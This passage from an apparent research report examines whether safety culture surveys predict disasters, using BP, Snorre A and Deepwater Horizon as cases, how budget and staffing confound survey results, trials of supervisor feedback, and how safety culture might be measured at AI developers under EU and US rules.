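At Toledo, operators were nearly twice as likely as operations managers to report such workarounds, a difference that a refinery-wide average would have hidden. At Carson, the two groups gave similar answers. The panel's other evidence often matched the survey results. In its interviews with more than 700 people, many hourly workers at Toledo described managers ignoring or dismissing hazards they had raised. At Cherry Point, where staff gave the most favourable survey answers, the interviews also revealed few problems.

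BP had already received similar findings in some earlier assessments. A November 2004 summary on Whiting described workers tolerating too much risk. Consultants from the Telos Group reported on Texas City itself in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

The panel's technical consultants found problems that the survey had not. The Cherry Point refinery had gone longer between tests of its relief valves, which release dangerous pressure, than its own procedure allowed. Some managers there quickly rejected this finding, although in 2002 a BP audit had raised concerns about overdue inspections. The panel worried that a strong safety culture had made people at the refinery overconfident.

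The consultants considered only one hazard imminent. It was at Whiting and involved rupture disks, which are thin plates that burst at a set pressure. Yet only 10 per cent of Whiting employees in jobs related to process safety disagreed that staff regularly followed written procedures, compared with 14 per cent across the five refineries. These employees as a group were also less likely than average to think that the refinery tolerated unapproved shortcuts. Cherry Point's manager told the panel that BP's refineries had "gotten to the point where they could not see risk", and workers who have stopped noticing a hazard cannot report it in a survey.

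The panel published its questionnaire, so other companies could have used it and built up the comparison figures it lacked. *The impact of the BP baker report* surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the panel's report came out. Respondents said the report was important but that few organisations had used the questionnaire.

### Snorre A

The survey of Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, came before its blowout. In 2004 the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well there while preparing it for reuse. Gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Helicopters took most of the crew to nearby platforms, and 35 people stayed to fight the blowout, according to Equinor Industriminne, an industrial history site about Statoil (now Equinor). They restarted the main generators, despite some risk of igniting the gas, and pumped heavy drilling mud into the well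 until it stopped flowing.

In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey of the platform with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The survey had given a favourable picture of the safety culture, but the investigations gave a very different one. A manager who relied on the survey would have had little reason to expect a blowout, one of the most dangerous kinds of accident a platform can have.

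The survey may still have been accurate in some respects. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) trace the blowout to how the pursuit of business performance had come to shape safety-critical work, and they credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. People who work well together can honestly rate each other highly while the company plans a dangerous operation badly.

Snorre A also shows the limits of asking whether people follow the rules. Wackers and Coeckelbergh note that the crew broke several safety regulations to save the platform. Most rule-breaking is not like this, but a compliance score would not distinguish the rescue from a careless shortcut.

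### Deepwater Horizon

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and leased it to BP. In November 2009, Transocean commissioned Lloyd's Register, an inspection and consulting group, to study its safety culture, according to a statement by Lloyd's Register in Energy Voice. Four fatal accidents had prompted the review. Two inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010 and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in focus groups and individual interviews, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of *New York Times* reporting. On 20 April the Macondo well blew out beneath the rig, and the explosion killed 11 people.

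Accounts of the review of the rig's safety culture differ sharply. Harper's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010) reprints a *New York Times* passage in which many workers feared reprisals for reporting mistakes or other problems. Workers also often saw unsafe behaviour, and some believed that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes the reviewers' more favourable conclusions that the safety culture was "robust, largely fair, and inclusive" and that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns.

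These findings can be reconciled, because a worker may be willing to point out a frayed cable and still be afraid to admit that he damaged it. If a questionnaire averaged both into one score for "speaking up", willingness to report hazards could hide fear of admitting mistakes. The fear was probably real, because British inspectors had already found something similar on four Transocean rigs in the North Sea. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that the inspectors praised the company's training and communication but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance".

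The review detected at least one serious problem, poor maintenance. Some workers had complained about maintenance a month before the blowout. The US Coast Guard later blamed poor maintenance, inadequate training and the bypassing of alarms and automatic shutdown systems for the crew's failure to control the disaster (*US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011)).

The crew had also told the reviewers that they could get a problem fixed if it was under the rig's control, but that they had little influence over Transocean's division or head office. This mattered because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the blowout to many decisions at all levels of Transocean and BP. Only 79 of the 126 people aboard on the day of the explosion worked for Transocean, and the reported interviews were with Transocean workers. Even a thorough review would have revealed little about how BP's engineers planned the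 well.

Most of what the review missed concerned process safety. The crew felt good about safety on the rig, but they judged it by the number of injuries that led to time off work, much as BP had at Texas City. They also considered Transocean's procedure for planning risky jobs sound, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not properly carried out its risk management at Macondo. On both points, the crew could have answered sincerely and still misled anyone who wanted to know how likely a blowout was.

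### Hindsight, and what defenders of surveys reply

Anyone who compares a survey with a later disaster knows which answers turned out to matter. The complaints about maintenance on the Deepwater Horizon look like a warning after the blowout, but in March 2010 a manager might reasonably have seen them as ordinary complaints in an otherwise good report. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same report, since a critic of Transocean can quote the fear of reprisals and a critic of surveys can quote the word "robust".

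Investigators also start out knowing that something went badly wrong, and a thorough search will turn up shortcuts and overdue repairs in many places that never have an accident. The Baker Panel found tolerance of serious deviations from safe practice at all five BP refineries, though the disaster that prompted its work had happened at only one. When a survey is favourable and an investigation is damning, part of the reason may therefore be that the survey asked people for their impressions while the investigators searched for faults.

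The purpose of an assessment also matters. After the Macondo blowout, BP commissioned a review from Kathleen Sutcliffe, an expert witness in the court case over the oil spill. She concluded that BP had created "a well elaborated safety culture". The Chemical Safety Board objected that she had not assessed whether BP followed its own policies at Macondo. Not everyone who looks back after a disaster finds a bad culture, then, but Sutcliffe was writing for a company defending itself in court.

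Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers the surveys from ten rigs, without saying which rig had the accident, and asking them to rank the rigs by risk. If the reviewers could not pick out the Deepwater Horizon, its survey was a warning only in retrospect. The test would need to cover several accidents, because reviewers who guessed would still put the right rig first one time in ten.

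Defenders of surveys reply that a good climate makes accidents less likely without ruling them out. Sutcliffe wrote that "a strong safety culture cannot eliminate all accidents", and the Chemical Safety Board quotes her with approval. Snorre A could therefore have been a fairly safe platform that was unlucky. But a single case can neither refute nor prove a claim about probabilities, so defenders who discount Snorre A also can't count the maintenance complaints on the Deepwater Horizon as proof that surveys work.

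They can also argue that managers failed at Transocean, rather than the survey, because workers described the maintenance problem and nobody fixed it in time. This is a fair point about maintenance, though managers had little time to respond because the inspectors left the rig only five weeks before the blowout. The argument does not apply to Snorre A, where managers received favourable survey results.

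A more practical reply is that many surveys cover safety in general, but a survey meant to warn of explosions has to cover valves, alarms and backlogs. The Norwegian leak study offers some support for using surveys in this setting, and the chemical study suggests that questions about visible conditions work better than questions about authority. Neither study shows that any survey questions can predict a disaster.

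Payne and colleagues also argue that statements unrelated to minor incidents might still predict severe ones. The ability to shut down equipment could matter little for small spills but a great deal when a unit is about to explode. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, for the same reason that Level 3 incidents were missing from their analysis.

The Chemical Safety Board still wanted companies to use surveys. It suggested that the US offshore regulator work with industry, workers and culture experts to develop assessment methods that the whole industry could use. It also wanted assessors to check workers' answers against what the company does in practice. On the Deepwater Horizon, that would have meant asking the crew whether they trusted the planning procedure, then checking the paperwork for the previous week's riskiest job to see whether anyone had followed the procedure.

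## Telling safety climate apart from budget and staffing

A hospital ward with plenty of nurses can check every dose twice. Its patients will probably suffer fewer errors, and its staff will probably say that the hospital takes safety seriously. Across many wards, survey scores would then seem to predict harm even if a good safety climate prevented none of it.

The pooled injury studies cannot rule out budget and staffing as the explanation. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between group climate and later injuries, but did not adjust it for what each employer spent. Better evidence comes from studies that measured working conditions alongside climate, and from field trials that tried to improve climate without adding staff.

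### Questions that already ask about resources

Some climate surveys include direct questions about resources. AHRQ's Hospital Survey has a dimension on staffing and work pace. In the current version, its four questions cover whether the unit has enough staff for the workload, whether people work longer hours than is good for patients, whether the unit relies too much on temporary staff, and whether rushing harms patient safety.

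Suppose two wards treat safety the same way, but one is short of nurses, so its staff answer 2 to these four questions while the other ward's staff answer 4. Averaged over the survey's 32 main questions, the short-staffed ward scores 0.25 points lower, which is nearly as large as the 0.28-point gap between Farup's two Norwegian departments. If a researcher finds that such an average predicts harm, staffing alone may explain the result.

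The simplest remedy is to leave the staffing questions out of the climate score and analyse them separately. A hospital manager still has good reason to ask them, since a shortage of nurses is dangerous whatever caused it. The answers may also reflect climate. If management has refused three requests for help from nurses, the nurses' complaint about staffing also accurately describes management's priorities.

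Resources are harder to separate from safety climate when they appear inside a question about something else. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) used the supervisor questions from Zohar and Luria's 2005 scale, one of which asks whether the supervisor makes sure workers receive all the equipment they need to work safely. A supervisor whose company will not pay for equipment may score badly on this question even if she argues hard for it.

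In theory, safety climate and resources differ. Zohar and Polachek describe climate as the priority that safety has over competing demands, which workers judge mostly from situations where safety and production conflict. By this definition, a company with little money can have a good safety climate. For example, a foreman with an old crane can still stop a lift in high wind, and his crew will notice that he lost an hour to do it.

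An older set of questions is closer to this definition. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, asked workers whether their supervisor "wants us to work faster, rather than by the rules" when pressure builds up. The answers still depend partly on staffing. A well-staffed crew rarely falls behind, so its supervisor seldom has to choose between speed and the rules. The crew may believe he puts the rules first without ever having seen him do so under pressure.

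### How resources, climate and harm might be connected

Researchers usually adjust for rival explanations, here by comparing units with similar budgets or staff numbers. Whether this works depends on why some units have more resources than others.

Resources may affect both climate scores and harm. For example, a hospital in a rich district may receive more money for reasons unrelated to its managers. The money pays for more nurses, which prevents falls and leaves the nurses less tired, so they give more favorable survey answers. Adjusting for staffing is right in this case. If wards with equal numbers of nurses have equal harm whatever their climate scores, the survey was only measuring staffing.

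Resources may also result from management's priorities. Managers who care about safety spend more on it, and their staff notice that they care. Spending is then one way good managers prevent harm, so a researcher who compares only units with the same budget removes much of the difference between good and bad managers, and may wrongly conclude that the survey failed to detect it. The adjusted result would show only whether staff perceptions are related to harm after accounting for spending.

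A third possibility is that climate affects harm through resources. People who can safely tell their manager that the workload is dangerous are more likely to ask for another engineer and get one. Adjusting for headcount would then hide any benefit the climate had through that hire. Idris, Dollard and Winefield, in *Integrating psychosocial safety climate in the JD-R model*, proposed something similar for Malaysian workers. They treated psychosocial safety climate, which concerns how well management protects employees' mental health, as a precursor of the demands and resources in people's jobs.

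In a study of 600 hospitals included in the review by Vikan and colleagues, adjusting for staffing and other working conditions removed the link between survey scores and deaths. Rich hospitals may simply have more nurses and happier staff, in which case the survey added nothing. It is also possible that safety-minded managers hire more nurses, so the survey detected something real and the adjustment removed it. Both explanations could produce the same survey scores, staffing figures and deaths, so further analysis of those data alone could not distinguish between them.

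A regulator who only wants a forecast can worry less about causes. If she already has the staffing figures, the adjusted result shows how much the survey would add to her forecast. A company deciding whether to spend money on improving its safety climate needs to know the causes, because an adjusted result near zero could mean either that climate has no effect or that it works through hiring.

### What adjustment does to a correlation

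The simplest way to adjust for resources is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely climate and harm would be related among units with equal resources. With *C* for climate, *H* for harm and *R* for resources, the formula is:

partial r = (r_CH − r_CR × r_RH) ÷ √((1 − r_CR²) × (1 − r_RH²))

The part subtracted in the numerator, r_CR × r_RH, is the correlation that resources alone would produce between climate and harm.

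As an invented example, suppose that climate and harm correlate at −0.24, as in the pooled injury studies. Suppose also that resources and harm correlate at −0.30, and that climate and resources correlate at 0.50. Then:

partial r = (−0.24 + 0.15) ÷ √(0.75 × 0.91) = −0.09 ÷ 0.83 = −0.11

Controlling for resources removes more than half of the correlation between climate and harm. Climate then accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in harm that resources do not explain, and a study would need several hundred units to detect a relationship this weak reliably.

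The result depends heavily on how closely climate and resources are related. The table keeps the other two correlations the same.

| Correlation between climate and resources | Correlation between climate and harm after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.19 |
| 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 0.50 | −0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 |

If climate and resources are only weakly correlated, most of the original −0.24 remains after controlling for resources. Resources could explain all of it only if they correlated with climate at 0.80, which would make the two nearly interchangeable.

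The same numbers show what adjustment can hide. Suppose that climate really does lead to better resources, which then reduce harm, and that the correlation between climate and resources is 0.50. Standard path analysis, which divides a correlation among the routes that could produce it, splits the −0.24 into two equal parts:

−0.24 = −0.12 + (0.50 × −0.24)

The first part is the direct effect of climate, and the second is its effect through resources. The −0.24 in brackets is the effect of resources among units with the same climate, and it equals the original correlation only by coincidence. Climate would then be responsible for the full −0.24, and a researcher who reported only the adjusted figure would miss half of climate's effect.

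Measuring resources poorly causes the opposite error: climate looks more important than it is, because the adjustment removes only part of the effect of resources. A staffing record may include people on long-term leave, or count a safety engineer who spends most of the week on other work. If half the variation in the measure of resources were noise like this, the adjusted correlation in the example would be −0.18 instead of −0.11. A survey company that wanted a flattering result could get one by adjusting for a crude budget figure.

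### Studies that measured both

*How is safety climate formed* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019), a meta-analysis, provides the broadest evidence on what goes along with a good safety climate. It pooled 136 studies of factors that might shape safety climate. The table gives some of its results for individual workers' perceptions, corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

| Factor | Number of results | Correlation with safety climate |
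|---|---|---|
| Quality of relationships with supervisor and team | 21 | 0.70 |
| General organisational climate | 22 | 0.58 |
| Leadership | 36 | 0.48 |
| Job resources | 10 | 0.35 |
| Hazardous environment | 6 | −0.34 |
| Job demands | 30 | −0.23 |

If budgets had the same correlation with climate as job resources do, the result in the invented example would be −0.15. But "job resources" in these studies mostly means workers' control and autonomy, and a company can give people autonomy without spending anything. Job demands are probably closer to staffing, because a short-staffed team has more work per person. Job demands had a correlation with climate of −0.28 in health care and −0.14 elsewhere, so workload may be a bigger problem for hospital surveys than for surveys on building sites.

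The correlation of 0.35 for job resources is also rough. When He and colleagues divided the studies by type of questionnaire, they found correlations of 0.27 for general questionnaires and 0.13 for industry-specific ones, which could not average to 0.35. Nearly all the studies measured climate and its supposed causes at the same time, so He and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors produces a good climate. They suggest studying new organisations or merging companies, where researchers could measure conditions before a climate has formed.

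The meta-analysis suggests that safety climate may be harder to separate from workers' relationships with their supervisors than from money, so a researcher who adjusts only for budget may miss the larger problem. The quality of the relationship with the supervisor correlated at 0.73 with safety climate, about twice the correlation for job resources, though same-source bias probably explains part of this. When He and colleagues compared six features of the job and workplace, job resources and job demands together explained about 4 per cent of the variation in climate perceptions, against 18 per cent for general organisational climate and 9 per cent for leadership.

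Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 people to study how job demands and resources relate to safe working. Hazards and complex work were associated with burnout, and burnt-out workers worked less safely. Knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment were associated with engagement, and engaged workers worked more safely. The most important demand varied by industry, but a supportive environment was the most important resource in every industry. This makes the boundary between resources and climate even less clear, because support from managers is a large part of what climate surveys measure.

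Hospital researchers have come closer to testing the effect of staffing. In 2006 David Hofmann and Barbara Mark used answers from 1,127 nurses to compare safety climate with errors and injuries in 81 units of 42 American hospitals. Units with a better climate had fewer medication errors and urinary infections among patients, and fewer back injuries among nurses. For medication errors and back injuries, the relationship was stronger where patients had more complex conditions. These patients need more work from the same number of nurses, so the result suggests a good climate helps most when staff are under strain. The study does not show how strong the relationship would be among equally staffed units.

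Mark, Hughes and colleagues, in *Does safety climate moderate the influence of staffing adequacy and work conditions*, followed 281 units in 143 hospitals and measured staffing adequacy, work conditions, nurses' engagement, safety climate, and nurses' own back and needlestick injuries. Better work conditions and higher engagement were associated with a better safety climate, but neither work conditions nor engagement was directly related to injuries. Safety climate changed the relationship between work conditions and injuries, though not in the way the researchers expected. If the effect of work conditions depends on the level of safety climate, a single adjusted correlation cannot describe the effect of either one well.

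Staffing clearly affects patients too. Relias Media's *Patient safety suffers with poor work conditions* describes a study of 1,095 nurses in 51 intensive care units. Patients were more likely to develop bedsores and catheter-related urinary infections where nurses worked a lot of overtime. The researchers told Relias Media that support from managers also mattered, but in their published paper, Stone and colleagues described the effects of organisational climate as inconsistent. Their climate measure covered working life in general, so the study is better evidence that staffing matters than that safety climate has a weak effect.

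### Safety spending and financial strain

None of these studies measured what employers spent on safety. Yingbin Feng measured it for 47 completed building projects in Singapore, along with each project's safety culture and how hazardous the work was. He separated spending that regulations or industry practice required from spending that contractors chose to make.

Required spending did more to prevent accidents on projects with a stronger safety culture and more hazardous work. Where the culture was weak and the work less hazardous, it might not have helped at all. Voluntary spending was generally more effective. A plausible reason is that harnesses bought because an inspector will check for them do little good if the foreman doesn't care whether anyone wears them.

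Forty-seven projects is a small sample for testing how three factors combine, so the details of Feng's result may not hold elsewhere. But if the general pattern is right, neither a budget nor a survey can replace the other. For example, a regulator who looked only at spending would overrate the site where workers didn't wear their harnesses.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, provides better evidence that money itself affects safety. It compares injury rates at American companies with the companies' finances. Injuries increased when companies had more debt or an unexpected fall in cash flow, and decreased after an unexpected gain. Sudden changes in cash often have little to do with how much managers care about safety, so the finding supports the first explanation, in which resources affect harm directly.

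Cohn and Wardlaw did not measure climate, however, and a shortage of cash could also harm workers by changing what managers reward. A supervisor told to cut costs may stop praising people who take the time to work safely. Adjusting for resources would still be right, because climate would also differ between equally rich companies for other reasons. But restoring the budget might not immediately restore the climate, since workers may remember what happened when money was short.

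### Trials that changed what supervisors say

An experiment can avoid much of this difficulty. If researchers change how supervisors talk to their teams and leave staffing alone, a bigger budget cannot explain any improvement in climate. Several of these trials use a method Dov Zohar developed, in which researchers ask workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor and show the supervisor how often safety came up.

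Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, gave supervisors this feedback every week. Their own managers saw the same figures and told them that safety was a priority. According to a later paper by Zohar and Luria, 18 work groups in a metal-processing plant took part and 18 others served as controls. In the groups that received feedback, the share of conversations about safety rose from 9 to 58 per cent. Minor injuries fell and climate scores rose, while nothing changed in the control groups. This is the only supervisor trial described here that measured injuries.

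Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at an oil refinery, a pasta factory and a dairy, with 556 workers altogether. The feedback lasted three months, and observers recorded how often workers engaged in specific unsafe behaviours before, during and after it. At the refinery, most of these behaviours fell from between 20 and 30 per cent of observations to almost none. At the pasta factory, unsafe behaviour fell from 16 per cent to nearly zero. At the dairy, it levelled off at nearly 30 per cent.

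These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper describes no control groups at any of the three plants. Zohar and Luria report correlations of −0.57 to −0.91 between supervisors' safety conversations and workers' unsafe acts. But any two things that change steadily over the same months will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Zohar and Luria measured climate only at the refinery, where it improved.

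Resources had also changed somewhat. A multinational company known for its emphasis on safety had recently taken control of the pasta factory and had spent months trying to improve the factory's safety record. The dairy had just hired a safety officer. Either change could have made workers behave more safely without any feedback.

Some unsafe behaviour at the dairy was hard to fix by talking. Workers were supposed to keep doors shut, but anyone driving a forklift had to stop, open the door, drive through, stop again and close it. By the end of the study, workers were still jamming doors open in about 40 per cent of observations, a higher rate than for any other unsafe act. When safe behaviour takes time out of a busy shift, a supervisor's approval may not be enough, and the company may have to provide automatic doors or a longer schedule. An engineer at an AI developer who has three days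 to run a week of tests has the same problem.

The trial by Zohar and Polachek has the strongest design. They randomly assigned a heavy-manufacturing company's 26 production teams, 13 to feedback and 13 to a control group. Each supervisor in the feedback group had two sessions, six weeks apart and at most 45 minutes long. Graduate students with about an hour of training ran the sessions. They showed the supervisor how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to workers in recent conversations, and asked him to choose a target for each.

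A presentation by Zohar (2014) gives a short example of each sort of message, "Take a break if you're tired" and "This job must be completed on time". Zohar and Polachek wanted supervisors to combine the two, for instance by mentioning the relevant safety rule while discussing a deadline. 313 workers completed questionnaires before and after the trial, and two outside consultants who did not know which teams had received feedback inspected the work areas.

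| Measure | Feedback teams, before | Feedback teams, after | Control teams, before | Control teams, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Perceived workload (1–5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| Inspectors' safety score (1–10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

Climate rose by 0.51 points more in the feedback teams than in the control teams. This is about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for two short meetings. The inspectors' scores matter more because they do not depend on what workers said. Before the trial, Zohar and Polachek had taken hazards off the inspection list if only senior management could fix them, so the better scores are unlikely to reflect new equipment or extra money.

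The fall in perceived workload complicates the result. Nobody hired more workers, but supervisors talked less about speed, and the teams felt less rushed. The feedback may have made work safer partly by giving people more time to do it. Time is a resource too, and a supervisor can grant more of it without any change to the official budget. Zohar and Polachek do not report whether the feedback teams produced less.

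The trial has other weaknesses. One supervisor chosen for feedback refused because he was about to retire, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and replaced it with another team, which slightly undermines the random assignment. The final measurements came only six to eight weeks after the feedback ended. The researchers had planned another round a year later but cancelled it when the company changed owners. They did not count injuries. Their paper reports average ratings of 0.77 to 0.84 for messages about teamwork on a scale whose lowest value is 1, so at least some of its figures must be wrong.

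Supervisors in both groups worked at the same plant and attended the same opening meeting. Some control supervisors may have started talking more about safety, which would make the measured effect too small. This could explain why the control teams reported improvements in their own behaviour, although workers who knew about the project may have given more favourable answers.

Construction is a harder setting because crews and sites keep changing. EU-OSHA's *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen* describes a Danish trial by Kines and colleagues at four sites. They coached four foremen in eight sessions over 16 weeks, and three other foremen and their crews served as controls. Before the coaching, workers said safety had come up in only 6 to 16 per cent of their conversations with foremen.

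Researchers made more than 22,000 observations of whether conditions and behaviour on the sites were safe. The share judged safe rose by 7 per cent in one coached group and by 12 per cent in the other, with no significant trend among the controls. Railings and coverings, which stop people falling, improved the most. Foremen talked more about safety without talking less about production or quality. But putting up railings also takes labour and materials, which the foremen must have found without a larger budget.

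In the Danish trial, only one of the two coached groups improved its climate scores, and only on one of the survey's seven dimensions. With 105 completed questionnaires, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate change. Still, the sites became safer while most climate scores stayed about the same, so a company that judged such a programme by the survey alone might have cancelled it.

Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, criticise earlier trials for concentrating on how supervisors talk to employees. They tested a wider programme with 520 health care workers in five organisations. Climate and safe behaviour were better in the intervention group than in the control group after the programme, but not before it. The improvement was greatest among people who also noticed changes to work procedures, which makes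 it harder to attribute the improvement to conversation alone.

Training also seems to raise climate scores. *Foremen's intervention to prevent falls and increase safety communication* (2016) followed 84 American construction foremen who took an eight-hour course. They and their crews reported better knowledge, behaviour and communication, and the gains lasted at least six months. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (2022), a meta-analysis of 100 samples, found that training improved climate and workers' knowledge, motivation and behaviour, and that climate improved more in high-risk industries. Because courses take money and working hours, these results are less able to separate climate from resources than a trial of short feedback sessions.

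In the trials, two conversations with a supervisor were enough to raise a climate score, so it is hard to argue that the score is just an indirect measure of the budget. The trials are much weaker evidence about why scores differ between companies that nobody has experimented on, and budgets could still explain most of that variation. The trials also don't prove that a better climate reduced injuries in Zohar's metal plant, since supervisors who reminded people to wear earplugs could have changed their behaviour directly.

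### What an AI developer would have to record

To find out whether a climate survey at an AI developer adds information beyond budget and staffing, researchers would need resource figures for the same teams that answered it. The most important figures are the number of people working on safety, the computing power they can use, and the time they have to test a model before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats resources and risk culture as separate measures, so a company that follows the code has a reason to record both.

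Headcount is the easiest measure to find and also the easiest to misread. Job titles don't reliably show who does safety work, because some engineers outside the safety team run safety tests and some people inside it spend most of their time on product work. Headcount also leaves out workload. A team of twenty that tests one model a year is better staffed than a team of forty that tests ten. A better figure would be the hours each team spends on safety, divided by the number of models it has to assess.

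Computing power can matter as much as people, because much of the testing consists of running a model many thousands of times. Researchers would need to know how many chip-hours a team used for safety work, how many it asked for, and how long its jobs waited behind other work. The amount used is not enough by itself, since a team may use little because it needs little or because it has learned that asking is pointless.

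To track testing time, the company could record the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, and the share of planned tests that staff completed. It should also record the original release date and any later changes to it. A team that finished all its tests in ten days is in a different position from one that asked for thirty days and got ten.

Comparing what teams requested with what they received would help to show whether safety teams are short of resources because the whole company is or because management gives safety a lower priority. If a chip shortage forces the company to refuse requests from every team, low resources are weak evidence of how it values safety. But if product teams get what they ask for and safety teams do not, the refusals are evidence of management's priorities, and adjusting for them would hide part of what the survey is supposed to detect.

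This problem is greater inside a company than between companies. Teams at the same developer share its overall wealth, so comparing them rules out the simplest rival explanation, that rich companies are both happier and safer. But the company's own managers largely decide how staff, computing power and time are divided among those teams. Researchers should therefore report the relationship between climate and harm both with and without adjusting for these resources, and state the causal assumptions behind each figure.

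Sudden changes in resources caused by outside events would be especially informative, as they were for Cohn and Wardlaw. Suppose a chip delivery arrives three months late and every team loses a third of its computing power. If climate scores fell equally everywhere, they would mostly reflect resources. If they fell only where managers responded by cutting safety tests, the survey would be measuring something other than the amount of computing power.

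A developer could also repeat Zohar and Polachek's trial by giving randomly chosen managers feedback on how they talk about release dates and safety tests. It would need to record headcount, computing power and testing time throughout. It should treat testing time as an outcome as well as a condition to check, because a manager who stops pressing for speed may give the team another week to look for problems.

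## What is known so far about safety culture inside AI developers

Developers that follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already have a reason to survey their staff about safety. Outsiders have much less information about safety culture at these companies. They can read published policies, a few surveys by other organisations and what employees tell journalists.

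### Rules in Europe and the United States

Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, roughly large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Measure 8.2, management must oversee whether the people responsible for these risks get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 covers "a healthy risk culture". The two measures overlap a little, because access to information often depends on whether colleagues are willing to share it.

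Measure 8.3 has seven examples of what a healthy risk culture looks like. Each would need different evidence.

| Example in Measure 8.3 | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Internal messages, and whether staff remember them |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Staff answers, and decisions that changed after a challenge |
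| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Rules on pay and promotion, and who reports to whom |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework | Survey results |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports | Logs of reports and responses |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The policy and the annual notice |
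| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks | Personnel decisions about people who reported |

Because these are only examples, a company could follow the code without running a survey. The code doesn't specify a questionnaire, minimum response rate or pass mark, so a company that does run a survey has to make most of the important choices itself.

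The survey example also combines staff's comfort in raising concerns with their knowledge of the channels and the framework. Comfort is close to what climate surveys measure, because it depends on how staff expect managers to react. An hour of training could improve staff's knowledge without making anyone less afraid of their manager, so a company that averaged the three scores could report progress when its safety climate had not changed.

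The missing response rate matters just as much. Suppose 40 per cent of staff answer a survey and 90 per cent of those say they are comfortable raising concerns. The company could truthfully publish the 90 per cent figure, although only 36 per cent of all staff gave that answer. The true share could be anywhere from 36 to 96 per cent, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. At BP's refineries, 72 per cent of the workforce answered the Baker Panel's survey, so non-response left much less uncertainty.

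A pass mark would be harder to choose because nobody has data linking a particular score to accidents at AI developers. The Baker Panel had to set its own pass mark without such data. For now, a regulator could more usefully require companies to report the questions, the response rate and the results for each team. The EU's AI Office can already ask companies for evidence that they follow the code, so officials may be able to see survey results that the public cannot.

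The United States has taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
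- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the companies agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

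These commitments are about controlling models, and none of them mentions culture, staff surveys or speaking up. A company could meet every deadline without asking its engineers what happens to people who delay a launch.

An auditor could have reason to ask staff about safety culture. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord, under which auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Some controls depend on people. If a company relies on engineers to report strange behaviour by a model, that control fails when they are afraid to speak up, and an auditor who looked only at software would miss the failure.

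Audits also depend on the audited company's culture. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests for years because its engineers had programmed them to cheat. Where staff don't care about safety, they can treat an audit as a formality, and the auditor may see only what the company has prepared. The accord gives auditors little help with this. The companies hire them, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments.

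### Ratings of company documents

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which explains how the company will assess and limit the dangers of its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks partly on culture.

xAI scored 50 per cent for risk culture. Its framework was the only one to mention surveys of employees, and the graders gave it credit for this because surveys can help to build a risk culture. But the survey in xAI's framework asks employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability and benchmark results. It is a forecasting exercise.

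An engineer's forecast of AI progress might help xAI plan its safety work, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the company's safety climate. Even if she predicted the next two years perfectly, she might not know whether her manager would support her if she reported a failed safety test.

The EU code covers the two kinds of survey in separate measures. Companies may use surveys to help estimate when their models will reach a higher level of risk, which falls under Measure 1.1, on the contents of the safety framework. The surveys in Measure 8.3 ask staff whether they feel able to raise concerns. By that standard, the survey xAI received credit for belongs under Measure 1.1, not Measure 8.3.

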